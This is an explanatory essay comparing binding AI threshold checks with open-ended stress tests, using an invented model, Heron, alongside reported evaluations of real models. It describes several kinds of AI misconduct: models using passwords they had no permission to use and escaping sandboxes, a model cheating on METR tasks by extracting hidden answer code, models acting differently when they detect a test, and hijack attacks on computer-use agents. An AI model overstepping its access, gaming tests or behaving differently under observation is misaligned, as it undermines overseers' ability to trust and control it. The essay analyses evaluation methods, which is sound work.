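# Required threshold checks and open-ended stress tests of AI models

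## Two reasons for testing an AI model

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI models to find out what the models can do and how they might cause harm. Some tests determine whether a company may release a model or must add safeguards first, and the company sets the method and the required score in advance. In other tests, people search a model for failures that nobody has listed yet and report what they find, but their findings don't by themselves decide what happens to the model. Older industries such as banking, aviation and nuclear power also use both kinds of test, and have had longer to work out which results should be binding.

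An invented case shows the difference. A company has built a language model called Heron and wants to know whether it would help someone break into computer networks. The company writes down forty hacking exercises, the tools Heron will get and a limit of ten attempts at each exercise. It also sets a rule that if Heron solves twelve or more, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before release. A month later, one team gives Heron the exercises on practice networks. Heron solves seven, so the company can release it with the ordinary safeguards.

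Six people on a second team spend two weeks looking for anything worrying in the same model. On the ninth day, one of them asks Heron to repair a broken backup on a practice server. Heron finds an administrator's password in an old log file and logs in with it without permission. The testers reword the request several times. The wording that most often triggers this behaviour does so in three of twenty tries.

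The company learns something different from each result, so neither corrects the other. The seven out of forty shows that Heron, with those tools and that many attempts, stayed below a threshold the company had set beforehand. None of the forty exercises involves passwords that Heron has no permission to use. The second team's result shows that a certain kind of failure exists, but not how common it is. The testers searched for the wording that produced the failure three times in twenty, so an ordinary customer would probably encounter it less often. If the team had found no failures, the company would know only that six people had failed to find any in two weeks.

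The first exercise is a *threshold check*, a test with a method and pass mark fixed in advance, whose result decides something such as release, required safeguards or compliance with a law. (For a dangerous ability, passing means scoring low enough.) The second is an *open-ended stress test*, a search for unknown or extreme failures, run for information and with no pass mark. Using one for the other's purpose can mislead people, for example if a manager quoted the seven out of forty to show that Heron is safe to leave alone on a server.

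### The basic terms

*Model evaluation* is the broadest term in this field. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, defines evaluation as measuring the performance or impact of an AI system, and safety evaluation as the part that deals with risks of harm. People disagree about what the term covers. For *Under the radar?* (2024), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain interviewed 16 experts and reviewed the literature. They found that some people use the term only for tests of the model and its outputs, while others also include studies of users and society.

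A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score, so that people can compare models. In *red teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. Red teaming is much less clearly defined than benchmarking. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and still found it unclear what the term covers and what role it can play in regulation. They thought red teaming valuable as a broad idea, but warned that companies and officials who offer it as a cure for every risk come close to "security theater".

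*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Heron's score depends on it, and the same model might solve fifteen exercises with a hundred attempts at each, or after some extra training on hacking. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) notes that the developer Anthropic, in its safety levels, counts tool use, further training and "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it work through a task in steps, as part of elicitation.

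A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. In Heron's case, the threshold would be a sentence in a policy, such as "can substantially help an unskilled person attack a company network", and twelve out of forty exercises is the company's attempt to express that sentence as a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published frameworks that tie deployment to risk thresholds. It finds that these frameworks differ substantially in how they put the thresholds into practice and test for them.

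*Certification* is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the general definition from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". A third party is somebody other than the maker or the customer. It can be a private firm, though for aircraft it is a state authority and the certificate has legal force. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that the product has been shown to meet specified requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, the standard's term is *declaration*, as Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation* explains.

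If Heron's developer announces that Heron scored below the limit, it is making a declaration, even if the score is accurate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls such announcements "threshold-absence claims" and argues that they should meet a standard of evidence that other researchers can check.

In an *audit*, auditors gather and weigh evidence, and they may look well beyond the model. Weidinger and colleagues mention a company's governance and documentation, with safety evaluation as one possible part of the audit. A company can audit itself or let outsiders do it. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, or it can end in a list of problems with no finding that anything meets a requirement.

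### Directed and exploratory evaluation

Writers on AI have had terms for something close to Heron's two tests since 2023. The clearest early statement is in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a consortium of companies and universities. The paper distinguishes *directed* evaluation, which tests models for known risks with clearly defined prompts, from *exploratory* evaluation, which is open-ended probing for new or poorly understood risks. It classes benchmarks as directed and red teaming as exploratory, and puts audits in a separate category.

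In their account, directed tests are easy to interpret and to compare across models, but they miss what is specific to one model and become outdated. Exploratory tests suit long conversations and agents (models that act through tools), but their results are hard to compare. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists a lack of standards for generalising and comparing results among the limits of red teaming.

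Vidgen and colleagues credit the pair of terms to Weidinger and colleagues, who had given it only a few sentences in a long introduction. In a directed evaluation, as Weidinger and colleagues describe it, somebody selects a target such as a risk of harm, turns it into something observable, and measures it. For example, the company could write thirty server-repair tasks containing stray passwords and count how often Heron uses one. With either kind of evaluation, somebody then has to judge the result against a standard such as "safe enough". Weidinger and colleagues also note that exploratory work can lead to new directed questions.

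Microsoft's red team describes a similar process in its own work. It had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists eight lessons, one of which is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already thought of. When a model gains a new ability, the red team explores it, helps define the new category of harm and builds probes that others can use to measure that harm. The red team identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies.

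The word "directed" describes how a test proceeds, and a directed test may or may not be binding. The MLCommons benchmark was directed but not binding. It had 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories and gave each model one of five grades. The best grade had a fixed cut-off, unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of the prompts, while the other four were based on comparison with a reference model. None of the 13 models tested earned the best grade overall and five got the worst, but the results had no consequences for any of them. Vidgen and colleagues withheld the models' names and warned against using this preliminary version to assess a model's safety. They also conceded that, with so little evidence about harm, it was unclear where to set fixed cut-offs, and that a good score shows only that the benchmark found no weakness.

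Conversely, red teaming can serve purposes other than open-ended exploration. HarmBench, one of the projects that Vidgen and colleagues list, turned it into a standardised comparison of 18 attack methods and 33 models. *Reality Check* (2025) includes a directed purpose among the uses of red teaming, which is to check that existing safeguards work. If Heron's developer committed in writing to holding back the release should a red team defeat the safeguards within forty hours, the red team would be running a threshold check. The name of a method doesn't show what its result is for, so whoever orders the test has to state this, preferably before the results come in.

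The reason for settling it beforehand comes from experimental science, where researchers have long distinguished confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which produce hypotheses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template on which researchers declare each analysis confirmatory or exploratory. For confirmatory analyses, they also commit in advance to the outcome they will measure, the statistical test and the decision rule. Exploratory findings count as suggestions and are judged by a different standard of evidence.

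*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how easily the two reasons for testing can overlap, even when researchers are careful. Its first phase consisted of exploratory probes, with fifty cases per condition. The researchers used those probes to inform the hypotheses they registered for the second phase, and they acknowledge that this makes the second-phase results less novel as predictions. This was not improper, but a prediction is weaker evidence when the people making it have already seen some results.

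### What other industries do with their results

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together experts from eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. It published the main lessons in June 2025 in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*. In aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, technologies must pass strict tests before deployment. These requirements often arose from well-documented failures. They provide strong assurance but take a lot of resources and adapt slowly. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where what is being tested is closely tied to a changing environment, supervisors and firms may use tests mainly to learn about risk and less to trigger enforcement.

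Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft, said in the last episode of the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that pharmaceutical regulation emphasizes checks before a drug is approved. Some of the testing that regulators require after a drug is on the market never happens, partly for lack of resources. Software has faced less strict checks before release, and she suggests that this may be why it developed "bug bounties", payments to outsiders who find and report flaws. If she is right, strict checks before release can draw resources away from the search for problems they missed.

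Microsoft is an interested party. It develops and sells AI systems, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes its work to comply with the EU's AI Act. A regulated company has an obvious reason to favor the idea that tests can provide information without triggering enforcement. Independent experts wrote the case studies, and few people would dispute that aviation uses tests as gates, but Microsoft grouped the fields and drew the lessons for AI.

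The Ada Lovelace Institute, which has no models to sell, agrees on one point. In July 2024 it ranked the ways policymakers could use evaluations by viability, putting exploration first and mandatory testing before release last. But it also concluded that the methods need investment and that regulators need the power to block a release, which is less comfortable for developers. Rule-makers have not waited for the methods to mature. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice sets out how.

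The phrase "stress test" can mislead anyone who compares these industries, because it doesn't indicate whether the result is binding. In banking, it can mean an exercise that helps set how much capital a bank must hold, or one whose result sets no requirement. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, European nuclear regulators used the phrase for a review of how much plants could withstand beyond the conditions they were designed for. An open-ended stress test like the one Heron's second team ran has no pass mark.

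Anyone who sets up a testing programme for AI models therefore has to settle which tests should determine whether a model is released, which should only inform that decision, and how a result from one kind may come to be treated like a result from the other. The last part is the hardest. If the password incident delays Heron's release, although Heron passed the only test with a rule attached, then every finding by the second team can cost the company money, and the company has a reason to give the team one week next time instead of two. If the incident doesn't delay the release, the company releases a model with a known fault, based on forty exercises that didn't test for it.

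## How a required threshold check works

Before anyone ran Heron's forty hacking exercises, its developer had to name a harm, choose a measurable stand-in for it, set a limit, fix the tools and the number of attempts, and decide what counts as solving an exercise. Running the test and applying the rule came last. A mistake in an early step can do more damage than a mistake in the run because it doesn't show in the final score.

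### From a harm to a pass mark

Engineers who build aircraft controls follow a longer version of these steps, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes. The engineers first write down where a system will work and what it has to do there. They look for ways this could lead to harm and turn what they find into safety requirements. They then *validate* the requirements by asking whether they cover all the hazards, and later *verify* that the finished system meets them. A threshold check is a form of verification.

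Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on such systems for decades, claim that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though engineers verify mostly through code reviews and ordinary testing. They trace all the failures to the requirements. They cite the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. They give no count of accidents to support this sweeping claim, but Heron's case has the same kind of weakness, since the team ran the forty exercises correctly but nobody had thought of stray passwords.

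Both parts of this work are harder for a general-purpose AI model. Its developer can't describe the surroundings the model will operate in, because it doesn't know what customers will build. No one understands a trained model well enough to show how it will behave in every circumstance, either. The developer instead uses a *proxy*, a measurable task that it hopes will track the harm. Heron might solve the exercises but be useless against a network with alert defenders, or it might fail them because it lacked a tool that any criminal could download.

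The company also has to turn its sentence about harm into a number. Suppose it believes that a model able to solve 30% of all hacking tasks of this kind would substantially help an unskilled attacker, and that its forty exercises are a fair sample of those tasks. If it sets the limit at twelve out of forty, which is 30%, a model that could solve exactly 30% of such tasks would still score eleven or less, and pass, about 44% of the time, through luck in which exercises the company picked. With the limit at eight, it would pass only about 5.5% of the time.

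The gap between eight and twelve is a *safety margin*, the distance a company keeps between the level at which a test triggers action and the level at which it expects harm. The margin also has to allow for users finding better prompts and writing better software around the model after the test, and nobody can calculate in advance how much these may add. A larger margin causes more false alarms. A model that could solve 20% of the tasks, well short of the harmful level, would trigger the stronger safeguards 9% of the time with the limit at twelve and 56% of the time with the limit at eight.

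### Showing an ability and ruling it out

One genuine success that other people can check is enough to show that Heron can break into a particular practice network. This is called *ruling in* an ability. *Ruling out* an ability is harder, because a failure could mean either that Heron lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. To exclude the second possibility, the testers have to try at least as hard as the most skilled person likely to misuse the model, with the tools and computing time that person would have.

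The number of attempts can change the result. If a model has a 10% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, it will usually fail a test that allows one attempt. With twelve attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. Refusals can also lower the score. A model that declines every hacking request scores zero, although someone who persuades it to comply can use its full ability. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" variant, which has had little or no training to refuse.

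The EU Code of Practice calls for elicitation methods that match what misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their 2025 models against that standard. Anthropic reported giving its model five attempts at virology questions, and using tools and helpful-only variants. OpenAI reported twelve attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind reported between ten and fifty in its cybersecurity tests. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Those five may have used such methods without describing them, but outsiders can't use a low score from them to rule out dangerous capabilities.

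A developer that can't rule out an ability can still treat the model as having it and add the safeguards. This avoids an argument over whether the model has been proven to have the ability, but the safeguards also block some harmless users.

### What a clean result supports

The arithmetic is simple for checks that measure how often a model does something wrong. Suppose Heron's developer responds to the password incident by requiring that Heron complete more than 99% of server-repair tasks without using a password it lacks permission to use. The company decides to run 300 of these tasks and to pass Heron only if it never uses a password without permission.

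Call the true failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the next, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for it gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* for any large *n*. For 300 trials it comes to 0.99%, so a clean run supports the statement "below 1%". The 95% describes the method. A model whose true rate was 1% or more would get through this check at most 5% of the time. It does not follow that Heron, having passed, is 95% likely to be below 1%, which would also depend on how likely that was before the test.

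The table gives the bound for several test sizes and the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% or 0.5% would complete each test without a failure.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 74% | 22% |
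| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% | under 0.1% |

A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the company's limit, passes the check only about 22% of the time, since 0.995^300 is 0.22. The other 78% of the time, it fails despite meeting the requirement, which is called a *false alarm*. The company can reduce false alarms by running more trials and allowing some failures. With roughly 1,950 trials and up to twelve failures allowed, the same model passes about 82% of the time, and a model at 1% still passes only about 5% of the time. This takes more than six times as many trials, which is expensive if a person has to check each one.

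A *false pass* is the opposite error, in which a model that breaks the requirement passes the check. The 300-trial check keeps the chance of this at or below 5% if the company runs it only once. Suppose instead that the company adjusts Heron slightly after each failed run and tries again, but the true rate stays at 1%. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one clean result rises to about 40%. So the company also has to fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them.

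A model that correctly passes the check can still do a good deal of harm when many people use it. At a rate of 0.5%, ten thousand repair jobs would produce about fifty unauthorised logins. Rates in tests of real models can be far higher. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a walled-off computer environment. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, and the older Mythos 5 did so in 39%. Most of the scenarios had no solution except escape, so these figures don't predict how often the models would do this in ordinary work.

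All of this arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, and trials of AI models rarely are. The company might reach 300 by running 30 different repair tasks ten times each. If Heron always treats the same task the same way, those runs count as only 30 independent trials, and a result with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%. When repeats are partly correlated, statisticians use a rough correction and divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent trials, and the bound is about 5.3%. If no runs fail, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the company has to estimate it from other tests or assume the worst case.

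A safety test summarised on Anthropic's Transparency Hub website shows the difference (Anthropic, 2026). An automated attacker tried to hijack Claude Fable 5.1 while the model was operating a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases and succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, a rate of 0.07%. The two successes came in different cases, so the attacker got through at least once in one case out of seven. The 0.07% is a fair figure for repeated attempts at these 14 cases, but the test provides only 14 examples from which to judge other kinds of task.

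### Why the scoring rule comes first

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates a model's *time horizon* on software tasks. This is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by roughly how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

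METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same model behaviour. When it counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

If a company had promised stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed below that threshold under one of METR's scoring rules and exceeded it under the other two. A company that chose the rule after seeing the results could have picked the outcome it preferred. Researchers who run drug trials guard against this by specifying their endpoints in advance.

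METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so METR could have published only the resulting figure of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this would have put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR instead said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the standard rule can underestimate the model's ability. When the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. Fixing a rule in advance prevents people from picking the result they prefer, but the measurement can still be unreliable.

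METR still reported that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy or could fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgment may well be right, but it is an expert opinion, and the reader might expect a test result. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR supported a similar conclusion with a usable measurement, which had an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

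Cheating affects some test results much more than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects the model's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding information on the web. Anthropic lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better detector caught nine more improper solutions. In METR's test, excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that distinguish a strong model from a very strong one.

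### How a check expires

METR already had few long tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, and METR regards measurements in that range as unstable. If a model failed all five, the zero-failure formula, applied to successes instead of failures, would give a 95% upper bound on its success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. METR therefore couldn't rule out that the model can do almost half of all such tasks.

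The shortage of long tasks hardly mattered when METR assembled the test, because models failed at much shorter ones. The tasks haven't changed since, but models have improved and can now do work of a length that almost none of the tasks cover. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to design each one and a skilled person has to spend days or weeks finding out how long it takes.

Heron's check would become outdated in a different way. If the company's next three models all solve 38 of the 40 exercises, each triggers the stronger safeguards. That is the cautious outcome, but the company can't tell from the scores whether a model gives amateurs some help or could shut down a hospital. It will want a second, higher threshold with a harder test, and it may be writing both while a finished model waits for release.

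### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic is in a similar position with chemical and biological weapons. Its lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its tests, appeared on 22 September 2026. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities.

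Anthropic didn't have to prove that Opus 5.5 passes the CB-1 threshold to reach its decision. In its summary for the slightly older Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. Opus 5.5 was about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had placed above the threshold as a precaution, so Anthropic placed it there too and added automated filters that block dangerous requests. Any developer that can't rule out an ability can do the same.

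Anthropic did claim to rule out the CB-2 ability, based on automated tests and on experts' work with the model. Across all the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below CB-2. The experts found that Opus 5.5 still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise in the area didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

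Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again found that the model did not reach CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes its system card on an exercise in which people worked on research problems with the model's help, 16 of them on viruses that infect bacteria and 16 on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. They have never given a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

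Anthropic hasn't published a cutoff for any of these results, such as how many working days saved or what feasibility score would put a model over CB-2. CB-2 is therefore only partly a threshold check in the sense used here. The blogger agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but objects to the missing cutoffs, and doubts that the method will catch the first model that does cross the threshold.

Anthropic defined the threshold in words and attached consequences to crossing it, but experts decide case by case whether a set of results shows that a model has crossed it.

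The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an online tracker of company terms, records that CB-2 used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new wording appears harder to meet. It was in place before Opus 5.5 appeared, so Anthropic did not rewrite it to suit that model. But Anthropic's models were already close to the threshold in June 2026, when the company described its finding for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

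There is a reasonable case for relying on experts. In October 2026 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that is weaker than Opus 5 on most tests. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use those predictions to design anything. A pass mark on the prediction score alone could have put Haiku 5.5 over the threshold but not the two stronger models. However, expert testing takes a lot of people's time, and MCNAIR's outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1 lists dependence on such tests as a concern.

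I find the reliance on comparison harder to defend.

Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold largely because it resembled Mythos 5.1, and placed Sonnet 5.5 below the same threshold because it was no more capable than Opus 5.5. This reasoning works as long as the finding for the reference model was right and each increase in capability is small. Even small increases can add up to cross the threshold, and the estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic hedged against this by giving Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than those it applied to Sonnet 5.5 on the basis of CB-1 alone.

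For AI research, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85% on a test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%. The company also checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. The lack of a margin on this second threshold has already caused a dispute. According to thezvi, METR estimated shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2 that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. The estimate concerned a somewhat newer internal model, but a best guess just under the threshold, with a range that extends well past it, is weak support for ruling out a doubling.

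### How a pass can mislead

A developer can follow every step and still pass a model that it should have stopped. This can happen because of weak elicitation, or because the exercises or their answers got into the training data and the model memorised them. Memorisation can produce a false pass in a check of good behaviour, but it is more likely to produce a false alarm in a check of a dangerous ability, where a low score counts as passing.

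Developers don't always know what is in their models' training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the only puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, in the model's training data were the public training puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the data had also included the public test puzzles. The mistake did not undermine the published scores, which came from a separate, semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained the model on.

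Training towards the test is harder to detect, because no test item needs to leak. Heron's developer could train the model on server repairs until it leaves every stray password alone, and then run 300 similar repairs without a failure. Heron might still use an access key found in somebody's email. In Anthropic's test of sandbox escapes, Opus 5.5 tried to cross a boundary in only 1.5% of cases, and the company credits recent changes in training. However, Anthropic modelled some of the scenarios on its training environments. The improvement may be general, but scenarios unlike anything in training would be better evidence.

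Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Mythos 5.2 and its general-release version mentioned a suspected test more often than those from other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

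## How an open-ended stress test works

Heron's six testers had no list of exercises and no score to reach, but they still needed a plan. What the company can learn from the password incident depends on what the testers did before and after the ninth day.

### From charter to report

The company starts by writing a *charter*, a page or so that names areas of concern and sets no pass mark. Heron's charter might name misuse of passwords, deception of users and damage to data. The charter also states how many hours the testers have, which systems they must leave alone and who will read their report. A very narrow charter turns the exercise into a directed test. Without a charter, the testers may look only for the problems they found in the last model.

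The company then gives the testers broad access. They may want a copy of Heron without its outer safeguards, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, and permission to build their own practice systems. Removing the safeguards lets them see what the model itself does, but someone has to test separately whether the safeguards would have stopped that behavior.

During the search, the testers adapt to what they see. If they notice Heron reading an old log file for no obvious reason, they follow that up, and they drop lines of questioning that turn up nothing. A program can do some of this too, and can run thousands of conversations overnight.

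When testers find something, they try to *reproduce* it. They run the same task again from the same starting point, and record the wording, model version and settings so that a colleague can repeat it. Heron's testers got three unauthorised logins in twenty tries with their most successful wording. Part of that result may be luck, because they picked the wording for its score. If they had tried ten wordings twenty times each, and every wording had a true success rate of 5%, there would have been about a 54% chance of at least one wording producing three or more logins. To correct for this, they can run the chosen wording another twenty times and report only the new runs.

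They also have to judge how much harm the failure could cause and how likely it is in ordinary use. Heron's scenario is realistic because people do leave passwords in log files, and the harm depends on what the password gives access to. A failure that needs several unlikely coincidences could be just as harmful but less urgent.

The report describes each failure and the conditions that produced it. It should also list the areas where the testers found no failures, and the hours they spent on each, so that readers can tell these areas from ones nobody tested.

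### What one failure proves

Reproducing a failure shows that it is possible, but, as with abilities, a search that finds nothing can't rule it out. The test also doesn't measure how often the failure happens in use. Suppose an automated tester makes 10,000 attempts on Heron and gets 40 unauthorised logins. Customers should not expect the same 0.4% failure rate, because the tester chose its attempts based on earlier ones and spent most of them where Heron looked weak. A better tester might have got 400 logins out of the same model, and a worse one might have got none.

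*ANCHOR* (2026) presents a new automated tester and compares it with an older one, Petri, on the model Claude Haiku 4.5. On a scale of harm and risk, the same model scored 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with the new tester. The new tester's developers had an interest in showing that it was stronger, and the two tools also put the model in different surroundings.

To estimate how often a problem found in testing will occur in use, the company needs to know how often the situation that triggers it arises and how often the model misbehaves in that situation. Suppose one job in 5,000 is a repair job with an administrator's password in a log file, and Heron logs in without permission in 5% of those jobs. The rate across all jobs is then one in 100,000. The six testers can measure the 5% by building more jobs of that kind, but the one in 5,000 has to come from records of how customers use the model,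 which don't exist before release.

The company needs a search because the 300-trial check would almost certainly miss this failure. The chance of seeing it even once in 300 randomly chosen jobs is 1 − 0.99999^300, or about 0.3%. Heron should pass the check, since its failure rate is far below the 1% limit, but over a million jobs the company should expect ten unauthorised logins. Random testing would need about 300,000 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Testers who already suspect log files need about 60 jobs that include a log file with a password in it for the same chance.

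### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A third method, between random testing and deliberate search, is to estimate the risk of rare failures from a smaller sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that the model refuses today might get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Even when no prompt in a sample has produced the harmful answer, a few are more likely to produce it than the rest, and those few account for much of the risk.

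Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the sample, convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a line through the ten highest scores. *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability exceeded by only one prompt in *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to rise in a straight line with ln *n*, which means that −ln *Q*(*n*) should shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

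For example, suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, *Q*(100) is 1 in 10,000 and *Q*(1,000) is 1 in 1,000. In base 10, their negative logarithms are 4 and 3, so the factor is three quarters. Multiplying by this factor twice more gives 2.25 and about 1.69, so *Q*(10,000) is about 0.6% and *Q*(100,000) is about 2%. The company would forecast that the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts works about one time in fifty, although no prompt in its sample worked more than about once in a thousand tries.

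Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, with prompts that asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main test of the single most dangerous prompt, which covered a range of sample sizes, 72% did. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, an error that gives developers false comfort. A tenfold error is too large to determine whether a model is just above or just below a limit, but the forecast can still warn that a problem not seen in testing will probably appear soon after release.

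The method has serious limits. The researchers drew the small sample and the large one from the same source, so the results don't cover users who ask for new things or attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, but they say deployed models handle billions of requests a day. Because the line is fitted to ten prompts, another sample could give a rather different forecast. Someone also has to name a behaviour before the method can measure it. Heron's developer could have used it to estimate how often stray passwords would cause trouble, but only after the ninth day.

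### Automated auditing

Anthropic released a tool in October 2025 that automates much of the work of Heron's six testers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the tool's first large trial. A researcher writes a short instruction in ordinary language, for example to see whether a model hides a mistake from its employer. A language model called the *auditor* invents a setting, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses. Another model, the *judge*, scores the conversations, and Anthropic has people review the most worrying ones. Using 111 instructions on 14 models, Anthropic found examples of deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight.

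According to The Decoder, some models in the trial reported their employers for "misconduct" that was harmless, apparently because of cues in the story. A high score for reporting wrongdoing could therefore reflect the auditor's plot as much as the model.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic later connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines chosen behaviours in more depth, so researchers can now search widely with Petri and follow up with Bloom. Anthropic also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

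Following up a finding is reasonable, but a rate from an automated auditor needs the same caution as the 0.4%. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that Petri's developers built it to find harmful behaviour, and that researchers later extended it to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. The paper's experiments showed that results can be sensitive to the background material the auditor receives, so two companies could both truthfully say they had run Petri on a model and still publish different rates.

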